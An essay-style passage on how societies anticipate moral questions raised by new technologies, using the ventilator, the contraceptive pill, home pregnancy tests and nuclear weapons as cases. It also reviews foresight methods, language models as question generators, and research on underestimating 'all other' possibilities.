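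In *Disruptive technologies, engineered concepts, and normative guidance*, Halsband (2025) argues that philosophers often overstate what a new concept can do. Before ventilators, clinicians and relatives knew how to treat a patient once they knew whether the patient was alive or dead. Ventilators removed that guidance, and a new concept restores it only if it addresses the moral considerations that made the old one a guide. Halsband proposes doing this by reflective equilibrium, a method in which people adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree.

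Events after 1968 mostly support Halsband. Disputes over whether brain death was really death began almost at once, according to *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies*, and by 1971 The Harvard Crimson was reporting that philosophers and theologians had attacked the committee's definition. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that nobody knew where the boundary between life and death lay, so doctors should err on the side of life. In a survey of more than 400 neurologists, 15 percent still insisted on the traditional definition. In 1976 a conference of the British medical royal colleges tied death to the brainstem, which meant that a patient with some remaining electrical activity in the cortex could be dead in Britain and alive in the United States. An American presidential commission gave a fuller justification in 1981, reasoning that a dead body can no longer organise and regulate itself.

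However, *Death pluralism* counts at least 83 countries with protocols for determining brain death, so a good deal of practical guidance came before any agreement about the underlying philosophy. Halsband's objection seems right about families and theorists, but less so about hospitals, which could follow a rule while its justification remained in dispute. When measuring lead times, the date when somebody names a condition should therefore not count as the date when people know what to do about it.

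### The pill and the home pregnancy test

Nickel and colleagues study the ventilator and two other medical technologies. They look in letters, interviews and oral histories for moral uncertainty, meaning that people do not know which values apply to their situation or how to apply them.

The United States Food and Drug Administration approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960. Married women, unmarried women, doctors and priests then faced different questions at different times. In 1962, some doctors argued in the letters pages of the *British Medical Journal* that the pill was not a medical treatment, because women took it for social reasons. By 1969, students and staff at a public university in California were debating whether the campus health service should provide birth control to students. Many Black women distrusted family planning clinics because of the history of white control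 over Black people's sexuality, and also had to contend with Black nationalist leaders who opposed contraception. Nickel and colleagues call this unevenness differential disruption, and it implies that one group can have long warning of the questions a technology raises while another has none.

Few of these questions were new. People had argued for decades about whether unmarried women should have contraceptives. The pill made the argument urgent because a woman could now use a reliable method without her partner's cooperation. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that states could not deny unmarried people the contraceptives they allowed to married ones, at least three years after the Californian debate.

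Nickel and colleagues leave out the pill's side effects because they study moral questions, but the medical question followed a different course. In 1961, about a year after the pill was approved, a British doctor reported in *The Lancet* that a woman taking it had developed a clot in her lungs. American regulators required a leaflet warning patients of the risk about nine years later. Somebody could have raised the possibility before 1960, because doctors had long known that pregnant women are prone to clots, and the pill works partly by imitating the hormones of pregnancy.

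The home pregnancy test went on sale in the United States in the late 1970s. Until then, a woman usually learned from a doctor or a laboratory that she was pregnant. In a 1976 letter to the *American Journal of Public Health*, before most Americans could buy a home test, a practitioner asked for legislation to limit the use of "such potentially dangerous kits", fearing for the reputation of laboratory technology. The letter raised a question about authority as much as accuracy. Nickel and colleagues conclude from their three cases that the record of uncertainty begins well after a technology is introduced, up to several years later, but this letter, which is part of their own evidence, is an exception.

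The doctors who objected to the test in advance had been thinking about who was competent to read the result, but the women who used it had other questions. Many took it alone and decided what to do about the result before they told anyone. They could use it privately at home, but they had to buy it in a shop, and some travelled to another town to do so because advice books and health officials associated its users with promiscuity.

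### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of people asking the hard questions before they started using a technology, rather than after, as with the ventilator. H. G. Wells published the novel *The World Set Free* in 1914, after reading the chemist Frederick Soddy on radium. In the story, aircraft drop "atomic bombs" that make cities uninhabitable for years. The surviving rulers meet to give up their weapons and form a world government, but one king hides some bombs and tries to seize power with them. Wells thus raised the questions of who could safely keep such weapons and how anyone would know that a government had surrendered all of them. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932, a year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

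Scientists had also raised the possibility of a runaway reaction. In his 1922 Nobel lecture, Francis Aston warned that an experimenter who released the energy of hydrogen might transform all the hydrogen on earth at once. In 1942, three years before the first test of an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether such a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it could not.

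In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, wrote a secret memorandum to the British government about a uranium bomb. They estimated that it would need about a kilogram of uranium-235. This was far too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but the questions they raised did not depend on that number. They warned that the wind would spread radioactive material, so Britain probably could not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable as a British weapon. They also saw that no shelter would protect a city, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of retaliation with a similar bomb. They raised these questions about fallout and deterrence about five years before the first atomic bombs were built, but almost nobody knew of them, and the public could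 not discuss either one until after Hiroshima.

The Franck Report, which a committee of scientists in Chicago under James Franck submitted on 11 June 1945, asked whether the United States should demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground before using it against Japan. The scientists warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race and spoil the chance of international control. They submitted the report eight weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, but too late to influence a committee advising the president, which had recommended ten days earlier that the army use the bomb without warning. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, had already suggested a demonstration to the secretary of war in September 1944, ten months before the bombing.

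People took decades to ask whether smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight and cool the land. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated in *The Atmosphere After a Nuclear War* that smoke from burning forests, cities and oil wells could block much of the sunlight over the northern hemisphere. The next year Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues found that the land could cool far below freezing, and named the effect "nuclear winter". Later researchers have disagreed about how severe it would be. By 1982 the United States arsenal had already peaked, at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, and both superpowers had planned for many years to attack targets in and around cities.

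The physics would have allowed scientists to start earlier. People knew that cities burn under bombing, and scientists had suspected since the eighteenth century that volcanic haze cools the weather. In 1975 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences studied how a large nuclear war would affect the climate. It considered the dust that explosions would throw into the air, but not the smoke, and concluded that the change would probably fall within the normal range. The committee had asked almost the right question, which may have made the subject look settled.

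Questions about the bomb may have been asked earlier than questions about the ventilator because people had longer to think about the bomb before using it. Novelists and physicists had thirty years to consider it. In Copenhagen, doctors used the new treatment almost as soon as Ibsen proposed it, and patients whose hearts kept beating after their brains had died appeared only later, as a by-product. This explanation fits both cases, but nuclear winter is evidence against it, since people thought about the bomb for four decades without asking whether it could cause one.

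### Twelve questions compared

The table's last column gives the state of each question ten years before the technology came into use, when a forecaster would have wanted it. The rows on streets and leaded petrol use the dates given earlier.

| Question | First use | First clear statement | Decisions that turned on it, with lead time | State ten years before first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should have the use of city streets? | 1890s | About 1915 | Cities admit cars, 1890s: about −20 years | Unasked |
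| Does leaded petrol poison the public? | 1923 | 1922 | First sale, 1923: up to +1 | Unformulable |
| Does leaded petrol harm children's intelligence? | 1923 | 1943 | First sale, 1923: −20 | Unformulable |
| Is a ventilated patient with a destroyed brain dead? | 1952 | 1957 | First ventilator switched off, 1954: −3, or 0 on Schwab's account; Harvard criteria, 1968: +11; model law, 1980: +23 | Unasked |
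| May unmarried women have the pill? | 1960 | 1969 or earlier | Supreme Court ruling, 1972: at least +3 | Open |
| Does the pill cause blood clots? | 1960 | 1961 | Approval, 1960: −1; patient leaflet, 1970: +9 | Unasked |
| Should women test for pregnancy without a doctor? | Late 1970s | 1976 | American sales begin, late 1970s: about +1 to +3 | Unasked |
| Could a nuclear explosion spread to the whole earth? | 1945 | 1922 | First test, 1945: +23 | Open |
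| Who may own a bomb that destroys a city? | 1945 | 1914 | Attempt at international control, 1946: +32 | Open |
| Would fallout kill too many civilians? | 1945 | 1940 | Hiroshima, 1945: +5 | Unasked |
| Should the United States demonstrate the bomb first? | 1945 | 1944 | Hiroshima, 1945: about +1 | Unasked |
| Would smoke from burning cities cool the earth? | 1945 | 1982 | Peak of the American arsenal, 1967: −15; treaty to cut long-range weapons, 1991: +9 | Unasked |

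At that point, seven of the twelve questions could have been asked but had not been, and three were open. Only the two about leaded petrol could not yet have been asked, because they depend on Midgley's 1921 discovery about tetraethyl lead. The question about the pill counts as open in its general form, which is whether unmarried women should have contraceptives.

The lead times vary too much for an average to mean anything, and whether they are positive or negative often depends on which decision they are measured against. Questions that appear to have come in time often came after the first decision. Doctors had already switched off ventilators, and millions of women had taken the pill before anyone warned them about clots. A positive lead time to a later ruling or treaty is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the question came in time for the people affected by the first decision.

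### How far the cases can support a conclusion

Because of how these cases reach the record, the table is an unreliable basis for estimating how many of the important questions about a new technology a forecaster will miss until after the first decision. Taken at face value, the estimate would be a third or more.

Writers tend to choose a case because it surprised people. Nickel and colleagues chose theirs from the available sources and from earlier discussions of the subject, and they warn that the three lie in a "narrow band". Suppose that people foresee a share p of all questions, that a historian writes up a surprise with probability s, and that a historian writes up a foreseen question with probability f. The share of surprises among the cases on record is then

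(1 − p)s / [(1 − p)s + pf].

If people foresee 80 percent of questions, and historians write up half of the surprises but only one in twenty of the foreseen questions, then surprises make up 0.10 / 0.14, or about 71 percent, of the questions in history books. Most of the questions in those books could therefore be surprises even if people foresaw most questions. Nobody knows the true rates at which historians write up either kind.

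The sample is smaller than it looks because four of the papers use the same case, the ventilator and brain death. The ventilator is the main example for Halsband, one of two detailed examples for Marchiori and Scharp, and one of three for Nickel and colleagues. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, by Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, uses brain death to illustrate how concepts mediate a technology's moral effects.

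Hindsight distorts the dates, usually in the opposite direction. In a well-known 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some groups how it ended, giving each a different ending. People who had heard an ending judged it more likely than people who had heard none, and they believed they would have seen it coming. A historian who knows about brain death has the same bias when reading old documents.

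At least two early texts come close to the question the ventilator raised, but neither states it clearly. In 1844 Edgar Allan Poe wrote in *The Premature Burial* that the boundaries between life and death are "at best shadowy and vague", a line that De Georgia uses as an epigraph. But Poe was worried about doctors who bury the living by mistake. In the early 1900s, half a century before Copenhagen, researchers reported that pressure inside the skull can stop the breathing while the heart still beats. As physiologists, though, they were describing a sequence of events, and their reports did not mention that somebody would one day have to decide whether such a patient was dead. Wells does clearly state the question about the ownership of bombs, because his characters argue about it.

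The same handicap affects the sorting of questions into unasked and unformulable, the part of the table that matters most for what forecasters can do. Anyone who already knows a question can put it in the words of an earlier decade, and will tend to think that somebody then would have thought of it. The smoke question, for example, looks easy now. A stricter test might require that someone at the time had a reason to put the parts together. By that test, the question about clots, which a doctor could reach by reasoning from pregnancy to the pill, is a stronger example of an unasked question than the one about streets. Cases that pass only the weaker test, that the question could be put in the words of the time, should count for less.

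Another error comes from forgetting questions that people asked in time. Few histories of the bomb would dwell on Aston's warning if the idea of setting fire to the sky were less dramatic. In 1974, biologists who had learned to splice DNA from different organisms called for a pause in some experiments because the work might create a dangerous microbe. They met at Asilomar in California the next year to agree on precautions, and the American government issued safety rules in 1976. Specialists remember this well, but most people have never heard of it because the feared outbreak did not occur. Routine questions are forgotten even more completely. Somebody must have asked in 1952 how to keep hand-ventilated patients free of infection, or who would pay for intensive care, but philosophers have not written papers about these questions.

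Selection and forgetting make people look worse at foresight than they are, and hindsight makes them look better. Nobody has measured the size of these errors, so they can't be assumed to cancel out. The finding that holds up best is a modest one, that people ask some questions about a technology early and others late, as they did with the bomb.

A fairer sample would start from technologies rather than from surprises. A researcher could pick twenty inventions at random from a list compiled for another purpose, record every question about them that later required a decision, and only then search the newspapers, journals and parliamentary debates of the preceding decades for each question. This is slow, because each question needs its own search and a failed search proves little. Published forecasts avoid part of the difficulty, because their authors listed their predictions before they knew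 the outcome.

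## Drawing up a list of possible questions

A forecaster who hopes to raise questions earlier than people did with the ventilator or the pill needs a search method that does not rely on chance inspiration. Existing methods produce different questions because they have different starting points, such as a survey of new research, a story, a list of values or the rules of an institution.

### Choosing a method

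The choice of method depends mainly on how much people already know about the technology. In *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025), de Jong divides the methods into two groups. With outcomes-oriented methods, researchers imagine what a technology will do and judge the results. With meaning-oriented methods, they examine the promises people already make about it, including who makes them and who will have to live with the consequences. On this view, researchers should study the promises early on, when almost any predicted outcome is a guess, and turn to outcomes as the technology matures.

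Every year of waiting leaves one less year to prepare, and waiting isn't always necessary. Long before anyone knew how to build a quantum computer, for example, people could ask what would happen to encrypted records if one could break the encryption.

| What people know | Method to start with | Questions it tends to find |
|---|---|---|
| A field of research, but no products | Horizon scanning, and a close look at the promises | Which ideas and rules the field may unsettle |
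| What the technology would do, but not in which products | Listing what institutions presuppose | Which rules would stop working |
| Prototypes and likely first uses | Exploratory scenarios, or Brey's method | Who would gain or suffer, and how |
| Any of these, with the decision ten or more years away | Technomoral scenarios | What people will argue about once their views have changed |

### Horizon scanning

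Horizon scanning means regularly reading sources such as research papers, patents and company announcements for early signs of change, and keeping a dated record of these signs. GESDA, a foundation in Geneva, publishes a scan called the Science Breakthrough Radar, which covers 42 emerging topics and the advances expected in each within 5, 10 and 25 years. For GESDA's *The Philosophical Lens*, philosophers gave individual interviews about how these advances might change people and societies. One result was that protecting each person's own data is no longer enough when software sorts people into groups and draws conclusions about each member from the group, so people may need a collective idea of privacy.

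That is close to a question somebody must decide, such as whether a person may object to a conclusion that a company drew from other people's data. Much of the rest is more general, such as calls to rethink rationality or agency, and requires no decision by a certain date. Anyone using a scan should therefore write down, for each topic, what it would let people do, which existing rule that affects, and who would have to act.

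A scan also needs repeating, because a single discovery can make a question possible to ask. Leaded petrol first went on sale only about fourteen months after Midgley's discovery, so a scan every five years would probably have missed the interval.

### Exploratory scenarios

A scenario is a short account of one way that things could go. *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, exploratory scenarios describe what could happen, and normative scenarios describe how to reach a chosen goal. Exploratory scenarios suit the search for questions because people can write them without agreeing on what is likely.

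To build a set of them, researchers choose the dimensions along which situations can differ, list the possible values of each, and combine them. Nanayakkara and colleagues take their example from a study of deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings of real people, in elections. Its dimensions included the actor, the motive, the channel and the phase of the campaign. With four actors, three motives, three channels and four phases, there would be

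4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 144 combinations.

Most entries on the list would be dull, but a few would raise something new. Suppose a campaign worker sends out a fake recording of the rival candidate by private message the night before the vote. Someone would need the authority to declare it fake before the polls open, and it is not obvious who has that authority.

A wrong value does limited damage because someone who knows the field can correct it. Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest consulting people who have run for office, who might mention online trolling. Omitting a dimension does more harm because the remaining combinations don't reveal the omission. For example, researchers who leave out social media will not write any scenarios in which a recording spreads there.

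The Futures Wheel is better for tracing the consequences of one change. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, chose it from 30 structured methods for brainstorming about AI. A group writes a trend in the middle of a sheet and asks what would happen next if it occurred. The answers form a ring around the trend. The group then asks the same question about each answer to form the next ring, and stops when there are three rings.

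A group that started with nuclear war in the middle of the wheel might have put burning cities in the first ring, smoke in the second and weaker sunlight in the third, and so reached a question that scientists did not ask until 1982. Hindsight makes this look easier than it would have been. The method also allows an entry only if everybody finds it plausible, which could have stopped them. An idea that only one person has reason to believe will often fail that test, so the group should keep a separate list of rejected entries.

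### Technomoral scenarios

In most scenarios, the technology changes but people's moral views stay as they are today. 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, considers this the most basic fault of scenario studies. It also finds that these studies treat moral matters haphazardly, because they usually rely on technologists' assessments, and that they tend to describe worlds without disputes.

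Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, explains why moral views change. Technologies have hard impacts, which are measurable harms with an identifiable cause, such as a drug that damages people's health. They also have soft impacts on how people relate to one another and what they expect of life. People mostly follow moral routines without thinking about them. When a technology upsets a routine, people argue until, with luck, they settle into a new one.

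The contraceptive pill is one of his examples. Religious authorities in the Netherlands warned that it would encourage licentiousness. Sexual morals did change, but most of his readers would not call the change corruption. A scenario writer in 1960 who assumed morals would stay the same might have asked how to keep the pill from unmarried women. In 1972, the US Supreme Court was deciding whether a state had the right to do that.

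Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, turned this idea into a procedure for writing what were later called technomoral scenarios. The writer first describes the technology and the beliefs, practices and laws that currently bear on it. The writer then collects the promises people make for the technology, the likely objections, and the replies to those objections, using a catalogue of arguments from past controversies. Finally, the writer judges which resolution is most plausible and describes the moral views that result. They applied the procedure to medical experiments on human beings, in a scenario set in the Netherlands from 2010 to 2030 as molecular medicine develops.

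The philosopher Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, objects that technomoral scenarios predict what people will argue about, not what they ought to argue about. The public may overlook an important issue because the technology is too complex or opaque, or may quarrel over a misunderstanding. The second problem hardly matters to a forecaster, since a decision based on a misunderstanding is still a decision to forecast. The first is serious, because questions that nobody is likely to argue about are the ones that go unasked. Technomoral scenarios therefore need to be combined with a method that does not depend on public debate.

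### Brey's anticipatory technology ethics

Brey's own method examines a technology at three levels. The broadest is the technology's basic techniques. For example, anyone who knew how nuclear power worked could see early on that every version of it would leave radioactive waste. The next level is what people build with the techniques, such as reactors, bombs and smoke detectors. The narrowest is a particular use in a particular place, such as a power station whose neighbours object to the noise.

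Brey thinks engineers can usually provide enough information about the techniques themselves. For future products and uses, he recommends consulting existing forecasts first, and then panels that include historians, sociologists and marketing experts as well as engineers. Science fiction can also supply ideas, if somebody checks whether they are feasible.

The researcher then compares every technique, product and use with a checklist of values under four headings: harms and risks, rights, justice, and well-being and the common good. To allow this, Brey restates each value as a condition that is either met or not. Privacy of information, for example, becomes people's ability to control who has access to information about them. The researcher can then ask whether people would still have that control if a brain scanner made their thought processes visible. A later stage judges how serious each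 issue is, how likely it is to matter, and which values conflict.

Brey's checklist includes harm to human capabilities, so a researcher who checked leaded petrol against it in 1923 would have had to consider something close to the question of whether it could harm children's intelligence. But Brey accepts that every checklist is incomplete. He criticises an earlier nine-item list for omitting autonomy, human dignity and informed consent, and admits that most lists would miss the proposal that advanced robots should have rights. He therefore recommends reading what others have written about the technology and asking the people it affects, as well as trusting one's own moral intuitions.

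### Listing what institutions presuppose

Lazar's method of starting from what institutions take for granted comes at the robot problem from the other side. Researchers can apply it to any technology within his technological horizon, in five steps:

1. Choose an institution and write down one of its rules.
2. Write down what must be true of people for the rule to work.
3. Ask which of these things the technology would make false.
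4. Write the question that somebody would then have to decide.
5. Look for the nearest existing rule, which may already contain part of the answer.

The second step is the hardest, because people rarely state what they take for granted. It helps to look for things that have always gone together, as heartbeat and breathing did before the ventilator. A person's body and memories are another pair, so nobody has needed a rule about which one makes someone the same person over time. Copying an AI agent separates them, because two agents then have an equal claim to the same past.

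| Institution | What it presupposes | Question if agents can be copied |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Nobody can create new voters in the weeks before an election | Does each copy have a vote, and if so, what stops whoever owns the most computers from winning? |
| Contract | The two sides have separate minds, and neither knows how the other will reason | Is a contract binding if copies of one agent negotiated it for both sides? |
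| Punishment | One individual did the deed, and that individual can bear the penalty | If somebody copies an agent after it has done wrong, which of the copies deserves the penalty? |
| Inheritance | Owners die, and their property passes to others | When must property change hands if its owner can always start again from a copy? |

A version of the question about voting can arise in public consultations even if software never gets the vote. An official who receives ten thousand comments on a planned road may want to know whether they came from ten thousand people or from one person's agents, and has to decide how much weight to give them either way.

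The contract question is much more immediate, because it arises as soon as a buyer and a seller use the same company's model. Each copy could estimate the worst terms the other would accept by working out what it would accept in the other's place. The nearest existing rule is that lawyers generally may not act for both sides of a deal, but it is unsettled whether two copies of a model count as one adviser or two.

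If the law keeps holding owners and makers responsible for the harm agents do, rather than the agents themselves, the assumption about punishment will never fail in court. The law would still have to settle a narrower question: whether a company must withdraw every copy of an agent after one of them does harm. Unlike a person and his neighbours, copies share their dispositions, so a fault in one is evidence of a fault in all.

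Companies can already own property indefinitely, and many legal systems limit how long a trust can tie up a dead person's wealth. People could ask today how long an agent may keep managing money according to the wishes of someone who has died.

Each of the four questions has one version that arises only if the law treats agents as persons and another that arises either way. The second kind will probably come up sooner, so a forecaster should write those versions down first.

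### Sliding from "if" to "then"

Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, would be suspicious of the question about punishment. He criticises the claim that, if smarter machines come to act more and more on their own, lawmakers must rewrite criminal law so that courts can blame the machines. Such a claim starts with a mere possibility but ends by demanding action now, by which point the reader has forgotten the "if". He calls this the foreshortening of the conditional.

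Nordmann's clearest example concerns immortality. He accepts that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder, but he rejects the conclusion that anybody who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. He also cites the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The rate had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later. According to the minutes, such patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nordmann thinks readers treat such an assumption as almost a guarantee.

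He also argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people waste it on incredible futures while present developments need attention. He would ask why anyone should now accept a particular promise about the future, rather than what the future will bring.

The usual reply is that a conditional claim is not a forecast. Someone who asks which copy deserves the penalty is not predicting that any court will face the problem. Lazar similarly denies that conditional claims can add to hype about AI. Roache (2008), in *Ethics, speculation, and values*, adds that banning scenarios judged too speculative would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important projects in ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unvoiced.

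The reply is correct about the logic, and Nordmann would agree, since he accepts the careful version of the claim about immortality. But he complains that the "if" gets lost as a claim passes from one writer to the next, and a careful author cannot prevent that. His point about scarce attention also holds, although it applies more to studying a question, which may take years, than to listing it, which takes minutes.

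A list can take account of both points if each entry states its condition and any evidence that the condition is coming true. As Nordmann observes, people treated global warming this way by first making sure that the trend was real. The evidence also needs updating, as his own example of machine agency shows. Machine agency was a remote prospect in 2007, but AI agents now carry out long tasks without supervision. This does not mean that courts should punish them, but the question deserves more study now than it did then.

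### Language models as question generators

Language models can write questions faster than any group of people. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) describes AI agents that searched the web and wrote 1,499 forecasting questions. The researchers evaluated the questions by expert ratings, variety of topics, and how often they had to be annulled compared with human-written questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. They also checked that more capable AI systems forecast the answers better. These tests help show whether the questions are well made, but not whether people would have missed them.

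There is some reason to doubt the questions a model writes from the news. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) criticises two datasets of questions that models wrote from published articles. In one of them, many questions describe a combination of events so specific that a sensible forecaster would expect the answer to be no, yet the answer is yes because the article had already reported those events. Questions that a model writes from an article also tend to be about what the journalist noticed.

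Models seem more useful for prompting people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, collected 38 ideas for consumer health products, such as estimating heart rate with a phone camera. For each idea, a model came up with several situations with different users and settings, played the people involved, and condensed the result into a five-sentence story. Participants then suggested harms and benefits. Among those who had read no stories, 79.1 percent of answers about harm concerned privacy or well-being. Those who had read the stories spread their answers more evenly over all 17 types of harm.

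The difference is large, but the plan for each story already included a potential harm and a way for the product to fail, so some readers may have been repeating what they had just read. The experiment shows that stories usefully widen the range of answers people give, but it doesn't show that people think of harms the model had not already generated.

Govers and colleagues tested AI help on teams. They designed the AI help in five workshops with 28 people and evaluated it in ten more with 54. Some teams used the Futures Wheel, some used Empathy Mapping, in which people imagine what someone affected by the technology would see, hear, think and feel, and others worked on a blank sheet. AI help improved the quality of the results when teams considered a chatbot companion, but improved it little when they considered a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients. The researchers suggest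 that current AI may be limited where deep expertise matters. That is plausible, but two cases are not enough to confirm it, because a chatbot and a kidney system differ in many other ways. The teams used the AI less when first producing ideas than when later sorting them and choosing remedies, and they preferred to decide for themselves when to consult it.

*IntelliAsk* (2026) compares questions written by models with questions written by human reviewers. Three models each wrote one question about each of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Annotators read the papers and scored 572 question-paper pairs without knowing whether a model or a human reviewer had written the question. The models tended to fall short on questions that needed critical thinking and knowledge of the field. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Reviewing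 a finished paper is also easier than asking questions about a technology that does not exist yet.

Models may be least reliable at choosing which questions to keep. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) finds that language models are brittle judges of whether an idea is new, and warns against using them where the result matters. A model used to filter the list could delete the one question that nobody else had thought of. It is therefore better for people to write their own list first, then ask a model for additional users and settings, and decide for themselves what to delete.

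### How lists go wrong

Some lists repeat the questions asked about the last technology. Checklists and the catalogue of past arguments in technomoral scenarios both encourage this, because they consist of past worries. In the early twenty-first century, people discussed nanotechnology much as they discussed chemicals. Swierstra wrote in 2013 that 99 percent of public attention went to toxic particles and environmental damage, and that almost nobody asked how the devices would affect quality of life. At least one attempt at a list should start without a checklist, and the presuppositions of institutions are a good starting point.

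Lists also suffer when the participants are too alike. The practitioners who objected to home pregnancy tests missed what would worry the women who bought them. Palmås, Benner and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Excellence Requires Human and Social Context*, complain that research projects often bring in the humanities and social sciences late, to manage ethical implications rather than to help choose the questions. Empathy Mapping can partly help a group that cannot change its membership, though imagining what outsiders think is a poor substitute for asking them. Govers and colleagues had their teams choose two people to consider, one they could relate to and one they could not.

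Many exercises consider only harms. Brey tells researchers to look particularly for anything that may cause harm or violate rights, and Lazar admits that academics usually criticise. Inventors may instead focus too much on benefits, as Nanayakkara and colleagues suggest, because they have an incentive to present their work as useful. A list of harms can miss questions that arise when a technology succeeds. The ventilator raised its hardest question, whether a patient whose heart still beats can be dead, because it worked well. To find such questions, a group can ask what would happen if each technology did exactly what its makers intend and everybody could afford it.

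Finally, a good list is of little use if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Palmås and colleagues describe foresight as a speculative addition to research projects, often confined to peripheral parts of the work. Their example is genetically modified crops, where in several regions public discussion started only after companies and researchers had decided on the products and how to sell them. Brey includes an optional stage for assigning responsibility, but this stage should be required. Each entry should name who will have to make the decision, the date by which they must make it, and who will check before then whether the "if" is coming true. For the question about contracts, this might be a law commission, the year in which it next reviews the law on agents, and a member of its staff who finds out every six months how many companies let software negotiate for them.

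## Estimating what the list leaves out

Even a carefully drawn list should end with "something not on this list", with its own probability. Forecasters call this entry the catch-all. For a list of issues people may fight over once a new drug is on sale, the catch-all is the possibility that the biggest fight will be about something else. People tend to give it too low a probability, and psychologists have measured by how much in a few settings.

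### The car that will not start

The best-known measurement comes from Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, and theirs covered the reasons a car might fail to start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, summarize the experiment and its main figures. One group of students saw six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh entry, "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six branches removed. The researchers told all the students that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility, and asked them how many of every 100 starting delays each entry caused.

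Students who noticed that branches were missing would have moved those branches' share into "all other problems". The 93 students who saw the full tree gave that entry 7.8 percent and gave the starting system, ignition and mischief 39 percent together, so students whose tree lacked those three should have given "all other problems" 46.8 percent. They gave it 14.0 percent. Students whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches should have given it 61.1 percent but gave it 22.7. The first group nearly doubled the entry and the second nearly tripled it, but it should have grown sixfold and almost eightfold. Most of the missing share went to the branches the students could see. In the first group, the battery rose from 26.4 to 43.2 percent.

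Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience also adjusted too little. Those who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0 percent. Those whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief gave it 21.5 percent, when it should have been 44.1. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "all other problems", while students with the same tree moved only about a sixth. There were just 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

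Nobody compared these numbers with real cars. The "right" share is only what other people estimated when they saw the whole tree. The students may also have reasonably assumed that a diagram from researchers would include the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others, that the missing causes do not come to mind and that the labels are ambiguous. Trust may excuse a forecaster who misses gaps in an expert's list, but not a group that wrote its own.

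### Support theory

The usual explanation is support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a degree of support s(A), meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

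P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

The same event can have more or less support depending on how people describe it. A description that names specific cases usually gets more than a general one such as "something else", which names none. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) explain in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* that naming cases reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and draws attention to those they had already considered.

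Redelmeier and colleagues tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". "None of the above" got 50 percent on average. The other half had the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Those three and "none of the above" together got 69 percent. Gastroenteritis got 31 percent from the first group and 16 percent from the second.

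In another of their experiments, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Only one outcome could happen, yet the average estimates added up to 164 percent. People undervalue the alternatives when several of them are lumped together. They don't simply exaggerate whatever they are asked about, because when medical students estimated the probability that the same patient would either survive the hospital stay or die during it, with each student judging only one of the two, the averages added up to 99 percent.

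Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, describe the effect as a weight. The support for a lumped entry equals the total support of the things inside it multiplied by a weight w, which is usually less than 1. A rough value for w can be worked out from the experiments. If people gave the catch-all a share c, and the same contents got a share f on a fuller list, then

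w = [c / (1 − c)] / [f / (1 − f)].

| Who judged | Share given to the catch-all | Share on the fuller list | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, tree without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 0.19 |
| Students, tree without battery, fuel and engine | 22.7% | 61.1% | 0.19 |
| Mechanics, tree without starting system, ignition and mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 0.35 |
| Stanford doctors | 50% | 69% | 0.45 |

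The weights for the two groups of students are almost the same, although the groups were missing different branches. This is encouraging for the theory, but the groups had only 29 and 26 members. The professionals discounted the catch-all less than the students did.

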